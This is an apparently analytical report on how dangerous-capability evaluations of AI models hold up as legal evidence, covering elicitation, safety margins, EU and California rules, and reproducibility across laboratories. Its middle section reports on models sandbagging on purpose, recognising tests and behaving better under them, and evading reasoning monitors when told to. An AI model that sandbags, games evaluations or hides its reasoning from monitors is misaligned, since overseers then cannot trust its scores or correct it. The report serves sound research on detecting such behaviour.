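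Training can also raise a score by more than the model was hiding. One model improved by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised its score by only 13, and some honest models gained about ten points. A rise after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was hiding something. It is much better evidence about misuse, because someone who could retrain the model would get the higher score whatever the reason for it.

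Newer methods change a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such method did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-protected models. But a correction that worked on abilities hidden by training did not work on those hidden by instructions. Fine-tuning was still the most widely used approach in November, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

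### How did OpenAI test the worst case?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match.

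The retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every test and beat it by one point on one biology test. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is much better evidence about an open-weight model than a test of the released version, but the argument depends partly on the assessment of o3, so any undiscovered ability in o3 would weaken it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

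OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open models. It had not retrained those models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small additions can still carry open models past a threshold.

### What does the EU Code require?

Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Examples include more computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. They must also match the model's expected use, including the scaffolds and tools in products they plan and in existing products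 that use similar models.

The Code does not specify how capable a misuse actor is. Its separate security rules describe outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer could use that description, although a regulator might consider it too modest for a scenario involving a state.

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can retrain it, make unlimited attempts and work unobserved, so its developer needs to run an exercise like OpenAI's. By this standard, OpenAI's fine-tuning was strong, but its scaffolds may have been too simple, because Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which more elaborate scaffolds improved performance.

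The standard is less clear for a model that people can reach only through an interface. Users normally can't retrain it, unless the developer sells that service, and the developer can limit requests and close accounts. Strong prompts, a good scaffold, a large token budget and a helpful-only version might be enough to match them. (The helpful-only version represents a user who has found a way around the refusals.)

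But matching those users is only the minimum. The developer also has to use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid under-elicitation, and the hidden-ability experiments suggest that those techniques include training on correct examples. A developer that skipped fine-tuning because its customers can't do it would be relying on a narrow reading of the Code and ignoring the possibility that someone steals the weights.

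The Code also requires that evaluators have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix faults that lower scores. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

### How much elicitation do developers report?

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies' published reports with Appendix 3.2, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine described some elicitation, up from three of eight in the institute's previous edition.

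| Developer and model | Computing time or attempts | Scaffold and tools | Version with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Extended reasoning; repeated attempts | Biology, research and hacking tools | Weapons and AI research tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Repeated attempts | Security tools, browser, computing hardware | Given to outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extended reasoning | Described in a report on an earlier model | None recorded |
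| Meta, Muse Spark | Repeated attempts | Security and biology tools | Weapons and social engineering tests |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None recorded | None recorded | Tests of dual-use abilities |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

The comparison measures how clearly companies explain their methods, so a company may have done more than it published. But none of the entries mentions fine-tuning to improve a model's skill at a dangerous task, even though the best evidence on recovering hidden ability favors this method. An outside reader therefore can't tell from these reports whether any of the nine companies met the standard. The EU's AI Office may know more, because the Code requires signatories to describe their elicitation to it.

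### How large should a safety margin be?

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a measured result and the threshold to allow for error. The Code requires a margin that must account for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and improvements after the assessment, but it gives no formula for calculating one.

An estimate of the shortfall could come from how much earlier models gained when they were retested. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a hacking threshold at a time horizon of eight hours, meaning that a model can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical expert eight hours. Leading models have since passed that threshold, but it is still a convenient example. Suppose a developer has retested each of its last ten models a year after release, using the best methods then available, and divided the new time horizon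 by the original one. The invented ratios are 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0.

The developer can use the largest gain as its margin:

highest acceptable result = threshold ÷ largest past gain = 8 ÷ 3.0 ≈ 2.7 hours

If the next model resembles the last ten, its gain is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so the chance that it will be the largest is one in 11, or about 9%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would need a record of 19 models. The developer should also apply the margin to the top of the confidence interval. With a threefold margin, a model with a measured horizon of 2.5 hours and an upper limit of 3.5 would fail, because 3.5 × 3 is 10.5 hours.

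The weakest assumption is that the next model will resemble the last ten. If newer models benefit more from large computing budgets, as the AISI research suggests, gains measured on older models will be too low an estimate for newer ones. The record also covers only one year, while people can keep an open-weight model for as long as they like. AISI considers elicitation experiments a promising way to forecast later abilities. A developer without a long record could therefore test its model now with ten times the usual budget, and treat the result as an estimate of the performance ordinary users will be able to afford later.

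Few developers publish a numerical margin, and Anthropic no longer requires its old sixfold buffer. Setting a margin requires a numerical threshold, which some companies' frameworks lack, and a record of comparable results, which is hard to keep when tests saturate every few months. Publishing the margin also has disadvantages for the developer, since it would show how close a model is to the threshold and could make the margin a binding promise under SB 53. The Code requires developers to give details of the margin in their report to the AI Office, but the public version can be a summary that leaves out sensitive commercial information.

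### What if someone draws out more a year later?

Suppose the developer measures a horizon of two hours in January and releases the model, and an outside team gets nine hours from the same model in December. The January score may still accurately describe what the model did in that setup, but the conclusion that the model was below the eight-hour threshold was wrong. Whether the developer broke the law depends mostly on what it could reasonably have done in January.

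The developer is in the worst position if the outside team used a method that was already available, such as a larger token budget. In March 2026, AISI published results suggesting that tests with modest token budgets understate hacking ability, so a developer that used a low limit in January has a better excuse than one that does so now. If the team invented its method after January, the original test may well have been reasonable, which would also help the developer under California's good-faith exception.

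In Europe, testing a model as thoroughly as competitors do may not be enough. The Code defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as best, and the state of the art as going beyond that.

The outside team may also have added the ability instead of finding it. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, asking a model to act as a professional translator brings out its ability to translate French words, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies that ability. Retraining is harder to classify because a few examples may uncover a skill, while thousands may teach it. The distinction matters less for an open-weight model, since its developer should have expected people to retrain it.

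The discovery creates new duties even if the January test was reasonable. Under the Code, a developer must update its report within a reasonable time if testing methods improve materially or new evidence suggests its assessment was materially inaccurate. It can then restrict the model, unless it has released the weights. It also has to revise its margin. The score rose 4.5-fold, from two hours to nine, so to leave room for the same gain under the eight-hour threshold, the next model would have to score below about 1.8 hours.

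## What if a model underperforms on purpose or knows it is being tested?

When an outside team gets a much better result from a model than its developer did, the team has usually just tried harder. But the developer may have arranged the low score, or the model may have underperformed without being told to. Either would be sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. The model may also have behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested, which can raise or lower its score.

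### Who or what changed the score?

A low score alone doesn't show why the model did badly. If the developer arranged the low score, the evidence will mostly be in the company's own files, such as training data, the model's instructions, the settings of the tested version and messages between staff. An investigator would also compare the tested version with the one customers use, much as researchers compared emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road.

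If the model held back without being told to, the files would contain no plan to lower the score, but the score would probably jump after training on correct answers. Stronger evidence would be the model's written reasoning about failing on purpose. To find out whether recognising the test changed the score, evaluators need to run the same task with and without the cues that give the test away, and compare the results.

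A developer could train a model to do badly whenever it recognises a test, and experiments on the model might give the same results as if the behaviour had arisen by accident. In that case, only the developer's records would show who was responsible.

Intent matters most when the developer rigged the score. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not protect a developer that published the rigged result. The European Commission can fine a developer for negligence, so it would not have to prove intent, though intent would make the breach look more serious.

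A developer can also lower a score openly and for a good reason. As a safeguard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted refusals as failures. Both sets describe the product rather than what the underlying model could do.

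OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on a model's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 63% on 60 questions about practical biology, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The expert baseline was 80%, so the model passed it only when its roughly 16 refusals were counted as correct.

A model has no intent that a court would recognise, so if it held back without being told to, the dispute would be about what its developer knew, checked and said. The model's conduct does matter under one part of SB 53, which requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring. Deliberate underperformance in an ordinary biology test might have to be reported, because the Act excludes only deception in tests designed to elicit it. The developer could argue that a capability test is neither a control nor monitoring.

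If the model merely recognised the test, its result may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere, even if nobody intended that. A developer that knew this but published the result without saying so could be making a misleading statement.

### How often do models recognise a test?

The most direct way to find out whether models can recognise a test is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 pieces of real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

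Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and results also depended on which model had produced the real-use records. The method assumes that models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

Developers and outside testers also look for recognition that arises without a question. Their 2026 figures vary widely.

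| Model and setting | Share of runs | What counts as recognition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work | 9.6% | Written reasoning shows awareness of a test |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research's tests | 41% or 51%, depending on reasoning effort | Written reasoning shows awareness of a test |
| Claude Mythos Preview, behaviour tests | About 29% | Internal activity suggests the model is considering that it may be in a test |
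| Claude Mythos 5.2, behaviour tests | 43% | Internal activity links awareness of a test to a choice the model makes |

Both Astra figures come from OpenAI. For the lower one, OpenAI took more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its staff and had the model continue them with simulated tools. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness in 2.8% of the same tasks. For the higher one, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used scenarios designed to reveal sabotage and strategic deception, which are probably easier to recognise as tests. In the original staff sessions, which came from a mix of models, the rate was 0.76%, so models occasionally suspect a test during real work too.

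*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives the figure for Mythos Preview. The Mythos 5.2 figure appears in a critique by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic had an investigator use tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and scores of 6 or more counted toward the percentage. By the same measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was at 36%, Mythos 5.1 at 35% and Opus 5 at 32%.

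The critique's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A rate of 43% would be fairly harmless if the model usually mentioned its suspicion and carried on as before, but a serious problem if it usually became more careful.

### Does recognising a test change the result?

One small experiment suggests that a model can behave differently when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the sentence added, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's usual rate almost fivefold.

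The result is tentative. It comes from a few days' work on a single task, with a sentence chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing. The sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

OpenAI checked whether Astra behaved better in the simulated coding work because it was aware it was being tested. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness, so visible awareness does not explain the improvement. The check can't cover awareness that a model never writes down, and OpenAI has warned elsewhere that such reasoning may not stay visible.

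Outside testers have become more cautious about what they conclude. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out awareness of being tested as a partial explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. In September 2026, Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was aware of being tested and testing lasted only three days. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

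Most of this evidence concerns conduct rather than ability. A model that knows it is in a capability test could hold back, but its score could also be inflated. Li and colleagues cite work on models that used this knowledge to cheat.

### Has a model underperformed on purpose?

Models have underperformed on purpose in set-ups built to provoke it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 did this to avoid losing capabilities while pursuing a long-term goal. The goals testers put in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was.

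OpenAI told two models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They can therefore underperform when told to, but the test did not measure whether they would do so without being told.

Anthropic reported in July that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in ordinary use had found no sandbagging, and it reported the same for Mythos 5.1 in September. There appears to be no well-documented public case of a leading model lowering its own score on a dangerous-capability test without being instructed, trained or pressured to do so. How reassuring that is depends on how many cases the monitoring would miss.

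### How did testers do when they didn't know the answer?

The best public evidence on whether testers can detect deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a 2025 exercise by AISI and its partners, in which two of the five models were sandbagging. Testers were counted as correct about a sandbagging model if they were at least 90% confident that it was sandbagging, and about an honest model if that confidence was 50% or lower.

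| Round | Time | Underperforming models caught | Honest models wrongly suspected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without training the models | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 80 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

After the first round, the testers were confident that only one of the five models should be released, and it was one of the two that were underperforming. They caught that model in the second round but lost their confidence about the other underperforming model.

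Taylor and colleagues caution that the exercise was too small to estimate a detection rate. Detecting one out of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The organisers also built the models to be hard to classify, so ordinary models might be easier to classify. Still, the exercise is a reason not to rely on expert impressions, because these testers were specialists who knew that some of the models might be underperforming.

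### How well do the detection methods work?

| Method | Detection | False alarms | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with related models | Depends on how much the model hides | Depends on the cutoff | Scores only |
| Small random changes to the model | Promising, but not tested blind | No reliable rate | Weights |
| Training on correct answers | Restored full scores in both UK models | Some honest models also improved | Weights or a training service, and correct answers |
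| Inspection of reasoning | From nearly 100% to zero in OpenAI's tests | Suspicious-looking transcripts misled the UK testers | Full written reasoning |
| Reading internal activity | Correctly pointed to one UK model | Also pointed to honest models | Weights or the developer's tools |

The cheapest method is to compare a new model with similar ones. Evaluators predict its score from theirs and investigate if it falls well short. Suppose these predictions are typically off by eight points (one standard deviation) and evaluators flag any model that scores more than 16 points below its prediction. They would wrongly flag about 2% of models that are not underperforming on purpose. They would catch about half of the models that deliberately score 16 points lower than they could, which is roughly how far Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol fell on WMDP, but only about 16% of those that score eight points lower.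 The method also fails if the similar models were underperforming too.

Another way to detect deliberate underperformance is to make small random changes to a model's parameters. These changes normally make the model worse at a task. If the model has been underperforming on purpose, they may disrupt the underperformance more than the ability, so the score goes up. Tice and colleagues reported this pattern in 2024. Taylor and colleagues tried a related method, but only after they knew which models were underperforming, which makes it much easier to find a setting that seems to work.

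Training on correct answers was the most effective method in the UK exercise. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time, the testers would probably have caught the second underperforming model and cleared another honest one, but that some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

A person or another model can inspect the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI ran a monitor that reads this reasoning on WMDP questions that GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra got wrong only when told to underperform. When the models were also told to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 11% for Astra. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's cases. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none of the WMDP cases for either model, whatever their instructions.

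OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the monitoring findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade the monitors. The low figures therefore show how much a monitor could miss, not how often Astra sandbags. They still matter because finding no sign of sandbagging in Astra's reasoning is much weaker evidence than finding none in its predecessor's.

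Testers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. One simple method is to train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns that go with deception. In the UK exercise, probes correctly pointed to an underperforming model across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits in honest models, and the testers did not trust them enough to rely on them. Probes can also detect awareness of a test, though a model can recognise a test and still do its best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

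Anthropic's regular monitoring includes more advanced tools, which translate a model's internal activity into text. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An opposing lawyer would probably quote that statement against any witness who relied on such a tool alone.

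### What could an expert witness truthfully say?

A witness can't truthfully say today that a model was not underperforming on purpose. At most, the evidence supports a statement like this: "I looked for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none. My methods detect about 60% of models that researchers have made to underperform, and they wrongly flag about 10% of models that are not underperforming on purpose."

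Suppose the methods catch 60% of models that underperform on purpose and wrongly flag 10% of honest ones. These rates are invented, and they are more favourable than the UK results. If ten in every 100 models underperform on purpose, the methods would catch six and miss four. They would also flag nine of the 90 honest models and clear the other 81. Four of the 85 cleared models, or 4.7%, would be underperforming on purpose, so a clean result only about halves the original 10% risk. For a judge who began with even odds, a clean result would reduce the probability of deliberate underperformance from 50% to 31%.

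A positive result would also be weak evidence, because only six of the 15 flagged models would be underperforming. An attorney general who relied on the flag alone would not meet even the civil standard of proof.

The 60% detection rate needs a margin of error. If it came from catching six out of ten test models, the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%. At 26%, a clean result would reduce the 10% risk to only about 8%. Researchers also have to measure the rate on models they made to underperform, because they have no confirmed natural cases. A model that developed the habit by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

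Using several methods helps only if they miss different models. If their errors were independent, four methods that each detect 60% of underperforming models would together miss fewer than 3%, but at least one would flag an honest model 34% of the time. If all four missed the same models, they would still miss 40% together.

If the dispute is only about what the model can do, the witness may not need to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on correct examples of the task even if they don't suspect sandbagging. The witness can then report the higher score without proving why the first one was lower. The reason still matters if the claim is that the developer rigged the test or failed to report the model's deception. In that case, the developer's records are likely to be better evidence than any of these methods.

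## Do different laboratories get the same result?

A regulator that doubts a developer's score can ask another laboratory to run the test again. Suppose the developer reported 55% and the second laboratory gets 66%. One of them may have made a mistake, or scores on this test may normally differ that much between laboratories. A judge can't tell which without knowing the usual spread between laboratories.

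Chemists and engineers describe the spread of results with an international standard, ISO 5725. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), a national edition of its first part, divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to an accepted correct value, and precision is how close the results are to one another. If a laboratory's method never extracts all the sulphur from a sample, its results may agree closely but will all tend to be too low. Similarly, when elicitation is weak, the results of a capability test may agree closely but will tend to understate what the model can do.

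Precision depends on what changes between measurements, and the standard lists the operator, the equipment, its calibration, the environment and the time elapsed. Repeatability is precision when all of these stay the same, as when one laboratory runs a test twice in an afternoon. Reproducibility is precision when they all change, as they do between laboratories, so results usually vary more.

The EU Code of Practice also requires reproducibility, but uses the word to mean consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. That is closer to what ISO 5725 calls repeatability, even if a second laboratory does the work. Repeating a test this way is a good check on whether a developer ran it as described and reported the score honestly. It won't reveal a fault in the code, because the second laboratory would run the same faulty code.

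A court therefore needs different evidence for different claims. Rerunning a developer's code may settle whether the developer misreported its own test. To settle a dispute about what the model can do, the court needs reproducibility in the ISO sense, where another team follows the written method with its own staff, software and computers. The spread between such teams' results would also partly address the error-rate factor in *Daubert*.

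Neither kind of agreement requires identical answers. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that reproducibility for AI should mean that measured properties stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way. They want laboratories to report how much results vary across runs and hardware. Someone also has to decide how much variation is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

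### How far apart can two honest scores be?

To measure the spread, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), the current edition of the standard's second part, has several laboratories each measure the same sample several times. The variation inside each laboratory gives the within-laboratory standard deviation. The differences between the laboratories' averages, after allowing for that variation, give the between-laboratory standard deviation. The two combine like this:

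combined deviation = √(within² + between²)

Suppose the within-laboratory deviation is 3 points and the between-laboratory deviation is 6. The combined deviation is √(9 + 36), or about 6.7 points. Two laboratories that each run the test once will then differ by less than this amount 95% of the time:

1.96 × √2 × 6.7 ≈ 19 points

The √2 is there because both results vary. IUPAC's *repeatability*, an entry in a dictionary of chemical terms, notes that some fields define repeatability as a limit of this kind. For two runs in the same laboratory, the limit would be only about 8 points. The 11-point difference between 55% and 66% would not be unusual between two laboratories, but a single laboratory that got both scores should look for a fault.

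The developer's score of 55% is below a threshold of 60%, but the 95% interval around it runs from about 42% to 68%, so the score does not establish that the model is below the threshold. To establish that with 95% confidence in a one-sided test, the developer would need a score of about 49% or less. A score of 55% could still meet the civil standard, because it implies odds of about three to one that the average across laboratories is below 60%.

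More runs in the same laboratory would hardly help. Ten runs would reduce the deviation of the average from 6.7 points to about 6.1, and no number of runs would bring it below 6. If five laboratories each ran the test once, the deviation would fall to 3 points. If their average was 55%, the one-sided upper limit would be 59.9%, just under the threshold. Money for extra testing is therefore better spent on other laboratories than on more runs in the same one.

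This arithmetic treats the differences between laboratories as errors that are equally likely in either direction. That is reasonable when one laboratory marks answers slightly more strictly than another, but not when one gets a higher score because it gave the model more time or better tools. Averaging the two scores would then understate what the model has already been shown to do. So the laboratories need to find out why their results differ before they combine them.

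### What happened when government institutes compared scores?

The deviations of 3 and 6 points are invented. The best real figures come from late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores they measured on primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0).

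| Institute | Mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The standard deviation of the three mathematics scores was about 3.4 points before the correction and 0.9 after. For reading, it was about 4.7 points. With only three laboratories, the true deviation could be anywhere from half to six times these figures. The tests were also harmless and nearly saturated, so the figures may not apply to an eight-hour hacking task.

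The reasons the scores differed are more useful than the scores themselves. In mathematics, the American and Singaporean teams used the same worked examples in their prompts. The differences came from the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and from limits on how much the model could write. The teams found these causes only by sharing their code and logs and reading the transcripts together. An expert with only the three published scores could not have settled which institute was right.

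The reading scores differed because the American team spent extra time on its prompt, gave detailed instructions and had the model reason in steps, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. No team had made a mistake in reading, so Britain's 73.3% was an accurate measurement of a less thoroughly elicited model, unlike Singapore's first mathematics score, which was a measurement fault. Debugging would not remove a difference in elicitation, so a safety margin for poor elicitation would have to cover it.

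The network's second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise, the largest, tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles, normally with ten attempts at each. The teams first ran a common baseline to make sure their set-ups matched. Each team then varied different settings, such as the prompt, the tools or the token limit.

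This design is good for studying settings but poor for comparing laboratories, because the teams divided the work instead of duplicating it. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success rates. The choice between the two puzzle collections had by far the largest effect. This is a concern for any threshold that refers to "hacking ability" without naming a test, because whether a model meets it may depend on the test used.

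Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced one model's success rate and left the other's largely unchanged. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E in their analysis but as Model F in their summary. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter official account, also names Model F. The error is minor, but a lawyer relying on the finding would have to check the data.

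The American and British institutes also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, but they mostly ran separate, complementary tests. This covers more risks for the same effort but does not show whether the two institutes would have got the same score.

Other sciences usually answer this question with a round robin, in which many laboratories test samples of the same material and compare results. There appears to be no public case from 2026 of several laboratories running the same dangerous-capability test on the same model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met in Seoul in July and plans more work on agents. Until someone runs a round robin, an expert asked how much the results of a biology or hacking test vary between laboratories has no measured figure to give.

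### Where do the differences come from?

| Source | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | On about half the puzzles in one hacking collection, a model succeeded in some of ten attempts and failed in others |
| Test software | An update moved two Claude models' virology scores by 4 points down and 3 points up |
| Hardware and model provider | No reliable figure |
| Changes to a model behind an interface | No reliable figure |
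| Prompt and scaffold | Up to 9 points in reading comprehension; 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Token limit | Almost none for two older models between 2.5 and 5 million; from 9.8 to about 16 completed steps for Claude Opus 4.6 between 10 and 100 million |
| AI graders | Disagreement with people on 15% to 41% of agents' runs, depending on the grader and language |
| Task version | One wrong file name caused four of ten attempts to fail |

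Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. They can still vary with how the provider groups requests for processing, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the same network under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Providers may also serve the same model with different context lengths, or store its parameters less precisely to save memory. The guidance warns that these differences can materially change the model's capabilities, but gives no figure. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies.

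Looking for bugs when a score is surprising catches faults, but a laboratory that looks only then will agree with the developer's published score more often than it should.

A single run can mislead. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a benchmark used to measure the difference between two ways of setting up a model. When the researchers repeated identical runs, the difference changed by a median of 14.4 points and by 32.7 points in the worst case. The paper's rule is to label a result from one run "unreplicated" and not to treat it as evidence of an effect. A developer would need several runs to support a claim that a safeguard had lowered a model's score for a dangerous capability by ten points.

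Changes to the model itself are the hardest to fix. When people reach a model through an interface, its developer can alter it without changing its name, or withdraw it. *AgentStripes* (2026) points out that the model's behaviour may then be impossible to reproduce, although anyone can still recalculate the result from stored records. Trials often start years after the events, so unless the developer has kept a copy of the model, a court may have the transcripts but no model to test.

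Faults in the tasks are easier to fix, but they are also easy to miss. In the third joint exercise, a keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Most of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults didn't necessarily cause the failures. But a laboratory that had repaired its environment could get a higher score from the same model, and its opponent might accuse it of making the test easier.

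### Would two graders give the same mark?

Software can check whether a model found the password in a hacking puzzle, but it can't easily judge a laboratory plan, so evaluators use people or another AI model for that. In the third joint exercise, two AI graders disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average when judging whether an agent had behaved safely.

Raw agreement looks better than it is, because two graders who guess will sometimes agree. A chance-corrected statistic allows for this:

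corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Human graders in that exercise passed about 35% of runs. Suppose an AI grader passed 45%. Two graders who guessed at those rates would agree about 52% of the time. Correcting the actual agreement of 77% for chance then gives about 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for grading that decides whether a company may release a model or has complied with the law, and 0.70 for other grading of risk. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that he surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

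Disagreement between graders matters most when it goes in one direction. If a grader wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails, the total score hardly changes. In the joint exercise, the AI graders were more lenient than people in most languages, though both AI graders were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Where they were more lenient, they made the agents look safer than the human graders thought they were, and more runs would not correct that. An AI grader may also be inconsistent. *Beyond Leaderboards* reports one that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero.

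Human graders are an imperfect standard too. Seah and colleagues found that they sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run, and that some were more willing than others to say it couldn't be judged. Graders also need to see the same evidence. When AgentStripes rated the maturity of AI systems, corrected agreement on a system's level was 0.79 with the same file of evidence but 0.09 when the file changed. So two experts who grade different extracts from a long transcript may disagree mainly because they read different material.

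### Which ARC-AGI-3 score is the right one?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard set-up. Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up. Astra is therefore 21 points ahead of Fable's published score or 8.7 points behind it, depending on which of Astra's set-ups is counted.

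Each of Astra's two scores could be perfectly reproducible. ISO 5725 assumes that laboratories measure exactly the same thing in the same way, but these scores came from different set-ups. The standard set-up measures how models compare under common conditions, while the adapted one comes closer to measuring what Astra can do. Similarly, under the network's guidance, marking should be the same for every model, but evaluators may need different prompts and settings to find each model's best performance.

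If a law depends on whether a model can do something, the 100% is the relevant score, and a developer could not honestly use the 70.3% to argue that the model lacks the ability. If a regulator wants to rank two companies' models, only the standard scores are comparable. If a framework sets a threshold of 80% without specifying the set-up, both sides can choose the score that suits them.

### How can anyone check a secret test?

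A test is easiest to reproduce when everything about it is public. But a published test can end up in training data, so that a model answers from memory, and questions about biology or hacking may be dangerous to publish.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends openness by default, with exceptions for hazardous data, ways around safeguards and questions that could leak. It proposes that evaluators withhold some questions. Developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training, so, according to the paper, only withholding a large share of the test would reduce the risk substantially.

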